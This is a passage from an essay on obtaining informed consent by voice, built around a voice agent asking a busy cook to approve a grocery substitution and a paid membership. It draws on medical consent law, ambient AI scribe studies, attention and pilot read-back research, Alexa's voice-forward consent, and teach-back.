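With *deferred consent*, researchers enrol patients first and ask them afterwards. The protocol for *Pre-hospital pulse glucocorticoid therapy in patients with ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction* uses this approach because patients cannot give informed consent on the way to hospital. The British trial HEAT-PPCI compared the same two drugs as the Swedish trial, but its researchers did not tell patients about the study beforehand. Olsson and colleagues report that when the researchers asked for consent the next day, only 4 of 1,829 patients refused to remain in the study.

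That is a very low refusal rate, but it doesn't show that the other 1,825 would have agreed in advance. They had already received the drug when they were asked, so refusing could end their participation but could not undo the treatment. The Swedish answers suggest that many patients would have preferred to be asked earlier, even if they would have agreed. Relias Media's *Informed consent and STEMI research participants controversy* sets out the main objection, which is that almost all earlier STEMI trials had given patients a chance to decline first. As alternatives, it mentions a short form with only the essentials or a decision by a health proxy.

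The case for deferred consent in HEAT-PPCI depended on a life-threatening emergency and on two well-established drugs, which kept the added risk small. Nothing comparable justifies deferring consent to a delivery membership. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription also begins before the customer has properly considered it, but the HEAT-PPCI researchers had to come back and obtain consent, whereas the shop can start charging if the cook does nothing. Two-stage consent would suit the pasta order better, because the cook could approve the groceries at the stove and hear about the membership later.

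### The right time to ask, in law

The High Court's judgment in the medical negligence case *Thefaut v Johnston* (2017) describes a patient who had little opportunity to discuss a decision about surgery. Lisa Thefaut had severe back pain, and in May 2012 a surgeon, Francis Johnston, discussed it with her by telephone for about five minutes. He then sent a letter recommending an operation on a disc in her spine. Two weeks later, on the day of the operation, they both signed a consent form with the benefits and risks sections blank. They spoke briefly before surgery, when he was already in scrubs and she was under the effects of a painkiller and had to be woken.

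The letter was too optimistic. It gave "at least a 90% chance" of ridding Thefaut of leg pain and "every chance" that her back pain would settle. The experts put the chance of resolving or improving the leg pain at about 85 per cent and the back pain at about 50 per cent. The letter put the risk of nerve damage at 0.1 per cent, while the experts put it at 1 per cent, and it did not mention a risk of up to 5 per cent that even competent surgery would make her condition worse. Mr Justice Green found that Thefaut would have refused the operation if properly advised, and he held Johnston liable.

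Under *Montgomery*, a doctor's advice has to involve dialogue, and the judge agreed with Thefaut's barrister that this dialogue needs "adequate time and space". 2 Hare Court (2017), a London barristers' chambers, calls this a significant part of the decision. The judge accepted that a proper dialogue could take place in person, by phone or over Skype, as long as the communication was adequate.

Since Johnston's advice was also wrong, the case is weaker authority on haste alone. It still illustrates why the day of surgery is a poor time to explain risks for the first time. Thefaut was drowsy, already in hospital and, in the judge's words, "intent on proceeding", and would have had only a few minutes to consider anything new. The judge also quoted Lord Hope's opinion in the earlier case *Chester v Afshar* that many patients need time to think and take advice, and that doctors owe their duty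 to these patients as much as to those who can answer immediately.

Under section 4(3) of the Mental Capacity Act, anyone working out the best interests of a patient who cannot decide must consider whether the patient is likely to have capacity at some time and, if so, when. The subsection does not expressly require them to wait, but Cardiff University's *mental capacity* explains that other people may decide in someone's best interests unless the decision can wait until that person is likely to be able to make it.

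The cook has capacity, so section 4(3) does not apply to the pasta order. But an agent could still usefully ask its two questions, which are whether the person will soon be in a better position to decide and whether the decision can wait until then. The membership decision might only have to wait two minutes.

### Ambient scribes

Some clinics now routinely ask for consent in passing because they use *ambient scribes*, which record a medical visit and draft the clinical note. The patient has come to talk about something else, though usually not an emergency. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public documents from health organisations and found that the most common way of getting consent was for the clinician to ask aloud at the visit.

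Lawrence and colleagues also observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were using a scribe at NYU Langone Health in New York. Separately, they surveyed 103 patients who said they had attended a visit where one was used. After a brief description of the technology, 84 patients (81.6 per cent) agreed to its use. After a fuller description covering the AI features, data storage and the involvement of companies, 57 (55.3 per cent) agreed. Both figures come from the same patients, so at least 27 of the 84 who accepted the brief version, almost a third, did not accept the fuller one.

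The patients' other answers make it less likely that the fuller description frightened people with details they didn't need. At least 96 per cent said that how the audio was used, where it went and who could access it were important to their decision, and 59.2 per cent did not want the scribe's maker to have their data. These look like material facts under the reasonable person standard. More people agree when an explanation omits them, partly because they don't know what they are agreeing to.

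The exact size of the drop is less reliable. It comes from survey answers rather than decisions observed in a consulting room, and Lawrence and colleagues caution that their design cannot establish cause. The patients came from one health system, answered in English and were mostly well educated. They had also volunteered for an hour-long survey that paid 30 dollars, so they had far more time to think than most patients do.

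People may also find it easier to refuse in a survey than in front of a doctor. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one physician asked the researchers. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, covering more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients refused when clinics used standard notices, such as signs or a spoken explanation. The gap between refusals in the survey and in these clinics is so wide that a low refusal rate cannot be good evidence of informed agreement, although the clinics' patients may have been happier with the technology.

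A full explanation takes time away from the reason for the visit. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, mainly through interviews. One doctor estimated that introducing the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a ten- to fifteen-minute appointment. The same doctor did not feel able to answer every question about where the data went. Another described patients who agreed and then kept asking about the recording, which suggests that they had said yes before they had finished deciding.

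Some patients changed their minds during the visit. One agreed to the scribe but later asked the doctor to turn it off, and another did not want a sensitive matter recorded even after the doctor promised to delete it. Patients who agree at the start may not know what they will end up saying, so agreeing to let a scribe record a conversation about a sore knee needn't mean agreeing to let it record whatever comes up later. In the NYU survey, 35 per cent said they would censor themselves when discussing mental health, and 51.5 per cent when discussing illegal activity.

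Doctors sometimes try to anticipate this. In an interview with Huang and colleagues, one doctor reported usually not mentioning the scribe in very sensitive appointments, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. That may be considerate, but it depends on the doctor guessing correctly which patients would object. Huang and colleagues interviewed only doctors, so the patients' reasons for changing their minds are reported second-hand.

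*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports the results of a questionnaire given to 55 people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. The largest group, 43.6 per cent, wanted doctors to seek consent every time they used ambient AI. Another 21.8 per cent chose consent at every visit, which is hard to distinguish from the first answer, and the same share preferred that doctors not use it at all. Only 10.9 per cent wanted to consent once for all future visits. In answer to a separate question, however, 23.6 per cent said they would rather not be told when an AI scribe was in use.

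Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients about the scribe before the visit, asking again just before it starts, and giving them a clear way to withdraw. They also suggest partial consent, so a patient could accept the scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. Withdrawing is relatively simple with a scribe because the doctor can switch it off mid-conversation, but with a voice agent it may be too late once the agent has placed an order.

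## What a busy person takes in by ear

A voice agent with no camera can judge a person's state only from their answer, whereas a midwife can see that a woman is in pain and a doctor can see when a patient has stopped listening.

The cook's "yeah" is a considered answer only if the cook notices that the agent is speaking, understands the words, remembers the start of the request until the end, and weighs the proposal. Psychologists have mostly used beeps to study noticing, sentences in background noise to study understanding, instructions to pilots to study memory, and flashing lights to measure the mental effort of using voice systems. Nobody in these studies had to agree to a purchase, so the experiments' usefulness as evidence about consent depends on how closely each task resembles agreeing to one.

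### Noticing the voice

*Inattentional deafness* is the failure to notice an audible sound because one's attention is elsewhere. The psychologist Nilli Lavie explains it by *perceptual load*, the amount of detail a task requires a person to take in. On her theory, perception has a limited capacity and always uses all of it. When a task is easy, the spare capacity automatically goes to whatever else is happening, including sounds, but a demanding task leaves little or none to spare.

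Macdonald and Lavie gave people an easy or a hard visual task and played a brief tone, without warning, on the last trial. Utz, Knauss and Carbon (2022) report in *The unnoticed zoo* that 21 of 28 people noticed the tone during the easy task and only 7 did during the hard one.

Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, saw problems with this evidence. Each person was played a single tone and then asked a surprise question about it, so some may have heard it and forgotten, or been reluctant to report something they weren't sure of. The tone was also unexpected, whereas in daily life people often know what to listen for, such as an oven timer.

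They therefore ran four experiments in which people knew that a tone might come. In the first, 18 people wearing headphones searched a ring of six letters for an X or an N while white noise played. The other five letters were small Os in the easy version, and letters such as K, M and W in the hard one. On 17 per cent of trials, a faint tone sounded for a tenth of a second as the letters appeared. People doing the easy search detected 82 per cent of the tones, compared with 45 per cent for people doing the hard search. False alarms were also more common in the hard search (about 9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent), so people weren't just more cautious about reporting a tone. Raveh and Lavie combined hits and false alarms into *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone can tell a signal from its absence. It was 3.36 for the easy search and 1.34 for the hard one.

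In the second experiment, people reported the tone before they answered the question about the letters, which left almost no time to forget it. The hard search still reduced detection from 81 to 51 per cent. The third experiment included a tone on half the trials and required an answer every time, and the fourth removed the white noise. The hard search made people less sensitive to the tone in both experiments.

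This is good evidence that looking hard at something can make people miss a sound they are expecting. But the tone was 20 decibels quieter than the noise, and a kitchen speaker is normally much easier to hear than that, even over a running tap.

The evidence for the theory is weaker when the distracting task is also a listening task. Utz and colleagues describe four experiments in which Murphy and colleagues found no evidence that a more demanding listening task made people miss more of the other sounds. Murphy's group suggested that hearing keeps some capacity spare to serve as an early warning. Utz and colleagues present the experiments as a failure to replicate Macdonald and Lavie, but both results may be right, because Murphy's group varied the load on hearing and Macdonald and Lavie varied the load on sight.

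Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, point to a different cause, how hard people are thinking. Twenty students played air traffic controllers, guiding one or two aircraft along a route and working out the headings in their heads. They also watched for alerts from other aircraft, of which there were either a few or as many as 21, and pressed a button whenever they heard an alarm tone. They missed 28.76 per cent of the alarms when guiding one aircraft and 46.21 per cent when guiding two. The number of other aircraft made no difference.

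The second aircraft always appeared halfway through, so tiredness may account for some of the increase. The students also had a running score that ignored the alarms, which gave them a reason to put the aircraft first. If Causse and colleagues are right, a cook working out how to halve a recipe may be harder to reach than one watching a pot. On Lavie's theory, the cook watching the pot could be harder to reach.

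Experienced people can also miss sounds when they are busy. Utz and colleagues cite a flight simulator study in which 8 of 14 pilots failed to notice an alarm while landing during a sudden change of wind.

A voice may be harder to miss than a beep. Tillmann, Tuomainen and Swettenham (2020), in *The Effect of Visual Perceptual Load on Auditory Awareness*, gave teenagers an easy or a hard visual task and then, without warning, played either a beep or a man saying "Hi". Among typically developing teenagers, 73 per cent noticed the beep during the easy task and 20 per cent during the hard one. The harder task made no significant difference to how many noticed the "Hi". Each of these groups had only 14 or 15 teenagers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on speech. It also tested only whether they heard a greeting, and a person authorising an agent has to take in much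 more than that.

People can miss speech as well, especially when they are listening to someone else. Utz and colleagues describe an experiment by Dalton and Fraenkel in which people heard two conversations at once, one between women and one between men, and followed only one. Partway through, a man walked through the scene repeating "I'm a Gorilla" for 19 seconds. Seventy per cent of those following the women did not notice him, compared with 10 per cent of those following the men.

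The agent's request takes about eleven seconds to say. A cook deep in conversation might miss all of it, but a cook alone with a pot will more likely miss the beginning, before their attention has moved to the voice. In the pasta order, the request begins with the substitution, so that is the part the cook alone is most likely to miss.

### Making out the words

In *Dual-task costs of listening while driving in older and younger adults*, Bak, Arnold and colleagues (2025) tested how well people understand speech while driving. They put 24 younger drivers (average age 26) and 24 older drivers (average age 68), all with clinically normal hearing, in a simulator built around a full-size car. The drivers followed another car along country roads and city streets while listening to a woman read sentences over a babble of six voices, and repeated each sentence aloud. The researchers counted the keywords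 each person repeated correctly and compared the scores with those from the same test in a parked car.

Driving reduced the older drivers' accuracy but did not measurably reduce the younger drivers'. City driving made the older drivers less accurate both when the woman's voice was as loud as the background noise and when it was 4 decibels louder. Country driving did so only when her voice was louder, which is odd because the listening was easier then, and with groups this small it may be due to chance. The overall difference between the age groups is more convincing because it appeared in most of the conditions.

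Bak and colleagues report that both younger and older drivers kept less steadily to their lane when they had to listen and repeat what they heard while driving, most of all in the city with loud background noise. A young cook who understands the agent perfectly well may therefore still be distracted enough to scald a hand.

Repeating a sentence requires less understanding than agreeing to it. The drivers also knew that a new sentence would come every few seconds and that their only job was to repeat it, while the cook gets no such warning. The study supports the view that healthy young adults can usually make out speech while doing something else, but it provides much less evidence about whether they understand what the speech commits them to.

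Answering seems to take more effort than listening. In *Effects of verbal tasks on driving simulator performance*, Rann and Almor (2022) asked 74 students to keep a cursor on a moving target with a steering wheel. In the first of two experiments, the students either listened to spoken prompts or had to reply to them, and they steered worst when they had to reply. Their steering deteriorated as they prepared an answer and began to speak, then recovered while they were still talking. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* reports that talking also delayed the quick eye movements that drivers rely on.

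The effort of responding may help people remember what they hear. In surveys after each block of trials, Rann and Almor's student participants remembered the conversation best when they had had to respond. An agent that accepts "yeah" requires about the least demanding response possible. That lets the cook concentrate on the pot, but it probably does little to help the cook remember the details of the order.

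### Remembering the start by the time the end arrives

Someone listening to an agent can't look back at the price as they could in a written contract, so they have to keep it in *working memory*, the small store that holds information while a person is using it. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, summarise the psychologist Alan Baddeley's view that such information starts to fade after about two seconds unless the person silently rehearses it, and that new information can overwrite it. A spoken request makes both problems worse because the agent keeps talking, whereas someone reading a screen can set their own pace. While the cook is repeating "84 dollars" to themselves, the agent has moved on to the membership.

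Aviation provides unusually good evidence of what busy people take in by ear, because pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud and researchers can compare the two. In *The Influence of ATC Message Length and Timing on Pilot Communication* (Morrow and Rodvold, 1993), 16 experienced pilots flew a simulator while a controller radioed them instructions. Sometimes the controller gave four commands, such as a heading, an altitude, a speed and a radio frequency, in one message. At other times the controller split them between two messages, and the pilot read back the first pair before hearing the second.

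| What the pilot did | One message of four commands | Two messages of two commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read something back wrongly | 18% | 8% |
| Asked for a repeat or a confirmation | 65% | 33% |
| Left out some or all of the read-back | 60% | 35% |

The figures for the two short messages are combined, so they cover the same information that pilots had to take in from the single message. Splitting the information in two roughly halved the problems. It also made the exchanges longer, although most of the extra talk was routine.

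Pilots often had to ask for a long message to be repeated straight away because they hadn't taken it all in. With short messages, they usually read the commands back correctly, then forgot some of them once the next message arrived. Problems with the first short message came to light only after the pilot had read back the second in 84 per cent of cases. Digits from the second message appeared in 42 per cent of pilots' incorrect attempts to confirm the first.

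Morrow and Rodvold suspected that a short gap between the messages made this worse, but they couldn't show it. When they divided each pilot's gaps into shorter and longer ones, delayed problems were about equally common in both, at 27 and 29 per cent.

Listening also took attention away from other work. As a second task, the pilots watched a display for a particular pattern. They spotted it 19 per cent of the time in the ten seconds after a message, compared with 58 per cent forty to fifty seconds after. Some of this drop reflects the researchers' instruction to put communication ahead of the display, but it still shows how much attention a spoken message can use up.

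In a parallel study by McGann and colleagues, the pilots also received messages as text. Long written messages caused no more spoken problems than short ones, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in remembering speech.

Speaking speed also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han reported in 1998 that when controllers spoke at about 156 words a minute, 5 per cent of their instructions led to a read-back error or a request for a repeat. At 210 words a minute, the figure was 12 per cent. But controllers may speak faster when they are busy, and busy periods could cause errors for other reasons. Barshi and Farris tested undergraduates in 2013 and found that speed alone may not cause misunderstandings.

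Prinzo and colleagues analysed 51 hours of radio traffic from real flights, recorded in 2006 at five American control centres. Pilots made more errors as the number of topics in a message rose, such as altitude, speed or route, and the team advised controllers to include no more than three. But 84 per cent of the messages covered only one topic and fewer than 2 per cent covered three or more, so the evidence about long messages comes from few cases. Cardosi's group had set the limit at four instructions, and neither figure marks a point at which memory suddenly fails.

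Some of the numbers in this research also sound worse than they are. Prinzo and colleagues counted about 71 per cent of read-backs as faulty, but most of these only left something out, nearly always a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. Only 4 per cent of read-backs contained a wrong or transposed number.

Pilots have training, a fixed vocabulary and a good idea of what the controller will say next, so an untrained cook should do worse with the same amount of information. But pilots must reproduce every digit, while the cook can manage with "about 85 dollars", which makes the cook's task easier. We can reasonably expect cooks, like pilots, to lose more of a message as it gets longer, and a new set of figures to interfere with the previous one. Because the jobs differ, though, it would be wrong to predict from the pilots that 18 per cent of cooks will get a long request wrong.

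The pilots also weren't deciding whether they wanted to turn left. Flight instructions can be used to test whether people get the details right, which is part of consent, but not whether they have thought about those details.

### Weighing the answer

Psychologists often divide a simple task into perceiving something, choosing a response and carrying it out. According to one influential theory, people can perceive two things at once but can choose only one response at a time, a limit called the *central bottleneck*. Suppose the pot starts to slip just as the agent says "OK?". The cook can see the pot and hear the question at the same time, but can't choose an answer while choosing what to do about the pot, so the answer has to wait.

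The main rival to the single-bottleneck view holds that the mind has several separate pools of resources, and that two tasks interfere only as far as they draw on the same ones. Watching a pot and listening to a voice use different senses, so they should clash less than watching a pot and reading a screen. Causse and colleagues review evidence for both views and suggest that people have both a central limit and a separate limit for each sense. Rann and Almor describe a third theory, *threaded cognition*, in which the mind switches rapidly between tasks. Each mental resource can serve only one task at a time, and a central process allocates these resources about every 50 milliseconds.

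The bottleneck would do no harm if it only delayed the cook's answer briefly, but the cook may answer before it clears. "Yeah" is such a practised reply that it takes almost no choosing, and it gets rid of the question. These theories don't establish that busy people answer this way, but the women in labour who told the anaesthetist they had read the leaflet did something similar.

The AAA Foundation's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015) reported that drivers could remain impaired for up to 27 seconds after finishing a voice task, which is the best-known figure for how long the effect lasts. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) gives the full results. The study tested 257 drivers in ten 2015 car models. They drove a 2.7-mile route through a residential part of Salt Lake City and used the car's voice system to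 call contacts, dial numbers and, in most of the cars, tune the radio. A small red light at the edge of their vision came on every three to five seconds, and they pressed a switch as soon as they saw it. Slower presses meant the driver's mind was busier.

Drivers reacted more slowly during the voice tasks, as expected, and also afterwards, when they had nothing to do but drive. The effect was largest at first and then faded, and the researchers could last distinguish it statistically from ordinary driving at 27 seconds. On their five-point scale of mental workload, where 1 is driving alone and 5 is doing sums while memorising words, the drivers were still at about level 3 after nine seconds and level 2 after fifteen. Because the effect faded in this way, it would be misleading to say that a voice command leaves people seriously impaired for half a minute.

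These were also older systems, and some were hard to use. Workload during the tasks averaged 3.34, ranging from 2.37 to 4.57 across systems. Five days of practice helped a little, but the difficult systems were still difficult afterwards. In earlier work by the same group, workload was above 4 for drivers using a version of Siri that often got their words wrong, and 3 with a simulated system that had perfect speech recognition. Much of the workload therefore seems to have come from the systems' mistakes, which newer ones ought to make less often. But even the simulated system was more demanding than a phone call, and replacing a synthetic voice with a human one made no consistent difference.

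At least one study has now tested a conversational AI on the road. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, had 32 drivers talk to Google's Gemini Live. Both single questions and longer conversations put about as much load on the drivers as hands-free phone calls did, and on average their glances away from the road stayed well below the two-second safety threshold. The researchers came from Google and the consulting firm Exponent, so independent replication would be welcome, but the result is plausible because talking to a machine has become much easier. The AAA Foundation's researchers rated a typical phone call at about 2.3 on their scale, well below their average for the 2015 cars. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different roads and tasks.

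Both car studies measured how much a voice task interferes with driving, but neither tested whether drivers made worse choices. To judge the cook's consent, we need to know how much cooking interferes with the decision. The two effects are probably connected, since someone too distracted to react quickly to a red light may also be too distracted to consider a monthly charge carefully. But a driver might also react slowly to the light because they are giving the agent's question their full attention.

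Talking to busy people does not reliably free up their attention. NC State University reports on experiments in which drivers had to take control of a car. Conversational prompts helped them take over quickly when they had little else to do. When they were solving anagrams, they performed worse and the prompts made virtually no difference.

### Counting what the cook has to take in

The agent's request to the cook contains six separate facts:

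1. The shop has substituted one item.
2. The total is 84 dollars.
3. The cook will keep the delivery slot only by joining a membership scheme.
4. The agent is about to start that membership.
5. The membership is free for 30 days.
6. After that it costs 12.99 a month.

The request contains six facts, four of them about the membership. Counting topics makes it look simpler, because there are only three (the substitution, the total and the membership), which just meets Prinzo and colleagues' limit. Aviation researchers have had the same trouble with counting. An instruction to contact Minneapolis Center on 118.8 could count as one piece of information under Cardosi's earlier method, but Prinzo and colleagues give it a complexity score of six because the pilot has to remember every digit. If we count facts instead of topics, the cook has more to take in than Morrow and Rodvold's pilots did from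 one of their long messages.

The cook could also miss or confuse the facts in different ways. At 156 words a minute, the agent finishes mentioning the substitution about nine seconds before it says "OK?". The cook may not have been listening yet and, if they were, they have since heard three numbers and a description of a membership. The total comes next, and the cook could easily confuse it with the 30 and the 12.99 that follow. A cook who half remembers the total as "30 dollars" has made the same kind of mistake as a pilot who reads back digits from the wrong message.

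The monthly price comes last, so it should be the freshest in the cook's memory, but it also needs the most thought. To weigh it, the cook has to realise that the charge repeats, multiply it by the months they are likely to keep the membership, and decide whether a delivery slot is worth the total. The cook could hear "12.99 a month" perfectly, remember it all evening, and still have said "yeah" without doing any of this.

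Splitting the request into separate questions ought to help the cook more than it helped the pilots. A pilot who has acknowledged a heading must remember it until they turn the aircraft, and the next message can make them forget it. The cook can forget about the tinned tomatoes after approving them, before the agent brings up the membership.

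## How to ask aloud and check the answer

In 2021 Amazon gave developers of Alexa *skills* (voice apps) a way to ask users for personal data during a conversation. Previously, a skill that needed a user's address had to send them to the Alexa app on their phone. With the new feature, *voice-forward consent*, users could agree aloud. It is the best-documented case of a company asking for consent by voice, because Amazon published the script and researchers have criticised it in detail.

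### Voice-forward consent

Amazon's *Use Voice-Forward Consent in Your Alexa Skill* explains the feature with an imaginary taxi skill, Ride Hailer. A user opens the skill and asks to go to the Space Needle. Ride Hailer replies that it needs the user's name, current location and mobile number to find a ride. Amazon's own software then takes over, asks whether Ride Hailer may access those three things, and adds, "You can say 'I approve' or 'no'." The user says "I approve". Ride Hailer then quotes a fare of fifteen dollars and a ten-minute wait, and asks whether to book. The user says "Yes".

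In some ways this is better than the request the cook heard. Alexa asks about the data and the fare separately, and the user answers each one. If the user says nothing for eight seconds, Alexa stops waiting and the skill gets no data. For riskier permissions, such as access to a full name, Alexa also sends a one-time password to the user's phone. Oddly, though, the user in the script has to say a more deliberate phrase to share a phone number than to spend fifteen dollars.

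Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, identify four faults.

The first is time pressure. A cook might need all eight seconds just to put down the pot. The request also comes after the user has chosen a destination, when refusing will probably end the conversation and waste the effort. In Amazon's script, Ride Hailer tells a user who hasn't answered to grant permission in the phone app and then reopen the skill, which is much more trouble than saying "I approve".

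The sample request also contains too little information. It takes about twenty seconds to speak, yet it doesn't identify the company behind the skill or make clear whether the data belongs to the account holder or the person speaking. The only reason given for requesting the data comes from the skill itself and may be inaccurate.

Third, users couldn't withdraw consent by voice. The phone app lists a skill's permissions and whether the user has granted each one, so anyone who grants a permission there can see where to revoke it. Someone who agrees by voice doesn't see that list. According to Amazon, Alexa saves the permission after the user says "I approve" and doesn't ask again, so someone who says it while ordering one taxi grants a standing permission.

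Finally, Amazon's software and the skill speak in the same voice. Seymour and colleagues point out that a skill could imitate Amazon's request perfectly without handing over to Amazon. The imitation wouldn't unlock the data in the user's account, which Amazon controls, but it could make the user think Amazon had approved the request.

These criticisms come from comparing the script with privacy law and earlier research. Nobody tested how many users felt rushed or mistook one speaker for the other, so we don't know which fault does the most harm.

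The feature still appears to exist, at least for older skills. Amazon last revised its guide in May 2024, and the guide was still online in September 2026. Amazon's *Deprecated Features*, a list of withdrawn Alexa features updated in August 2026, doesn't include this one. But Alexa+ asks people to open the phone app to grant an add-on access to their information, according to Amazon's *Permissions*, updated in July 2026. They can revoke access on the same page, which fixes the third fault. However, someone with wet hands can't use the app, which is the problem that voice-forward consent was meant to solve.

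### What experts wanted

The same three researchers then asked eight experts from universities, industry and the public sector what a spoken request for consent should include. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023), they ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

The researchers drew up 41 statements from European data protection law, research on technology and privacy, and university guidance on obtaining consent orally. One was that a spoken consent request should include how long a company will store the data. The experts rated each statement from 1 to 5 on whether it was relevant, whether platforms could act on it, and whether users would find it usable. In a second round, they reconsidered the most disputed statements after seeing the group's ratings and comments.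 In a third round, the researchers asked them follow-up questions individually.

Seven requirements had a median rating of at least 4.5 on all three scales:

1. The request should explain how to withdraw consent.
2. It should sound clearly different from the third-party skill, for example by using another voice.
3. Agreeing should take a clear affirmative statement.
4. Users should have a voice command that revokes a skill's access to their data.
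5. The request should say whether anyone will use the data to track the user.
6. Every skill that uses spoken consent should publish a privacy policy.
7. The platform should regularly check that links to those policies still work.

The list supports two of the earlier criticisms, about withdrawal and the identical voices. This support is modest because the critics also wrote the statements, although the experts were free to reject them. The test for agreement was also loose, because the middle half of the ratings could spread across two points of a five-point scale. With only eight experts, one or two people could have changed the list.

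The experts agreed much less about what the request should tell people. All of them thought a company's reason for wanting the data was relevant, but they disagreed about whether and how the assistant should say it aloud. Some wanted the assistant to name the "data controller", the legal term for whoever decides how the data is used. One expert doubted that ordinary users would know the term and suggested saying who would have access to the data. The experts were cautiously interested in letting users ask questions before deciding, but worried that the assistant would give wrong answers.

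They also disagreed about when to ask for consent at all. A taxi company needs to know where the passenger is to send a car and fulfil its contract, so asking "Do you give permission?" suggests a choice the passenger doesn't really have. Seymour and colleagues recommend asking for consent only when people can refuse and still use the service. Otherwise, the assistant should briefly announce which data it will use and explain how to leave.

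The agent's request to the cook, "To keep your slot I'll start the delivery membership, OK?", sounds like an announcement but ends as a question. The cook can't tell whether "no" would cancel the membership, the slot or the whole order.

### What users preferred

*Privacy by Voice* (Sabir et al., 2026) studied a related problem. A skill can ask someone to say their phone number or age aloud without going through Amazon's permission system. The study aimed to design a short spoken warning for when a skill does this.

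They first interviewed 21 Alexa users. About half did not realise that some of the skills they used came from outside companies, which could receive their information. Most wanted a warning before they shared anything. One asked for it to be short, and another worried that Alexa might hear "no" as "yes".

The researchers then built 20 versions of a warning for a skill that keeps a to-do list. The warning lasted about ten seconds and explained that the skill was about to ask for personal information and would send it to outside developers. In half of the versions, the skill made a sensible request for a phone number to send reminders. In the rest, it asked for a home address to "complete the profile", which made no sense for a to-do list. The warning came before or after the request, in Alexa's usual voice or a different one, and with or without a notification on the phone. Some versions waited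 for the user's permission, while others carried on without it.

Another 160 people each watched videos of five versions and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like Alexa to adopt each one. The table gives the average ratings for spoken warnings that came before the request and didn't involve the phone.

| Type of warning | Usual voice | Different voice |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant data, waits for permission | 3.93 | 3.33 |
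| Relevant data, carries on | 4.03 | 2.62 |
| Irrelevant data, waits for permission | 3.93 | 3.30 |
| Irrelevant data, carries on | 3.55 | 3.25 |

People preferred Alexa's usual voice and preferred to hear the warning before the request. Whether Alexa waited for permission made no clear difference overall, but participants rated the versions that waited and used the usual voice as the most convenient. That is surprising, since these versions interrupt the task, but the participants were watching someone else being interrupted.

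The users disliked the separate voice that the experts had recommended. The study doesn't settle which group was right, because it measured preference and not comprehension. Nobody asked the participants afterwards who would receive the phone number. One person liked that the voice "matches the rest of the dialogue", but this similarity makes it hard to tell who is speaking. A separate voice may be unpleasant and still help people notice that another company is involved.

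A warning in the usual voice can at least name the company, which would help if the skill is honest. But a dishonest skill could use the same words. To prevent impersonation, the platform needs a voice or sound that skills can't reproduce.

### Checking the answer

Even a well-designed request doesn't reveal what the listener took in. There are several ways to check, and they catch different mistakes.

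The simplest check is to require a distinctive phrase. People in a kitchen often say "yeah" but rarely say "I approve", so requiring the longer phrase makes the agent less likely to act on a murmur that only shows someone is listening, a reply to a child or a misheard "nah". But Alexa tells the user what to say, so someone who caught only the last few words can still repeat the phrase. A phrase such as "join the membership" is a little better, since anyone who says it has at least heard that there is a membership, though perhaps not the price.

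*Read-back* checks whether a message was received correctly. When a pilot reads back an instruction, the controller listens for mistakes. Hospitals use a similar procedure for telephone orders. A nurse writes down the drug and the dose and reads them back, and the doctor confirms or corrects them. If the doctor said "fifteen" and the nurse wrote "fifty", the doctor can catch the mistake. In both cases the person who gave the instruction checks it, because they know what they meant.

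When a user gives an order to a voice agent, the agent should read it back. If a cook asks for two tins of tomatoes and the agent says "ten tins", the cook can correct it. This checks whether the agent heard the order correctly, but only if the cook is listening, and a busy cook may not be.

When the agent explains the terms of a purchase, the cook would have to be the one to repeat them. That would reveal a misheard price, but the cook could correctly say "12.99 a month" without considering that the charge will continue until they cancel.

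*Teach-back* is meant to catch misunderstandings like that one. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes the procedure. A doctor explains something, then says something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel examined. The patient describes what they have understood. If they have missed something, the doctor explains it differently and checks again, as often as necessary.

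| Check | Mistake it can catch | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The cook says a distinctive phrase | The agent acts on a stray "yeah" | The cook repeats the phrase without having heard the terms |
| The agent reads back the cook's words | The agent misheard the cook | The cook misunderstood the agent |
| The cook repeats the terms | The cook misheard a price or date | The cook doesn't realise what the terms mean |
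| The cook explains the terms in their own words | The cook misunderstood the terms | The cook understands but hasn't considered whether to accept |

### Does teach-back work?

The most encouraging figures come from patients leaving an emergency department. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* compares patients who had an ordinary discharge conversation with patients who also had teach-back. Staff assessed what each patient knew about their diagnosis, their treatment, their follow-up appointments and the symptoms they should return for.

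| Patients with a gap in at least one area | Without teach-back | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| At discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| At a later follow-up | 53.1% | 34.1% |

Teach-back made a large difference at first, but much of the difference faded. The first row matters more for consent, because a person needs to understand the terms when they agree to them, but the second also matters when the cook must remember to cancel a membership in 30 days.

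Teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation that took just over three minutes. That is reasonable in a hospital but far too long for a small purchase such as a tin of tomatoes.

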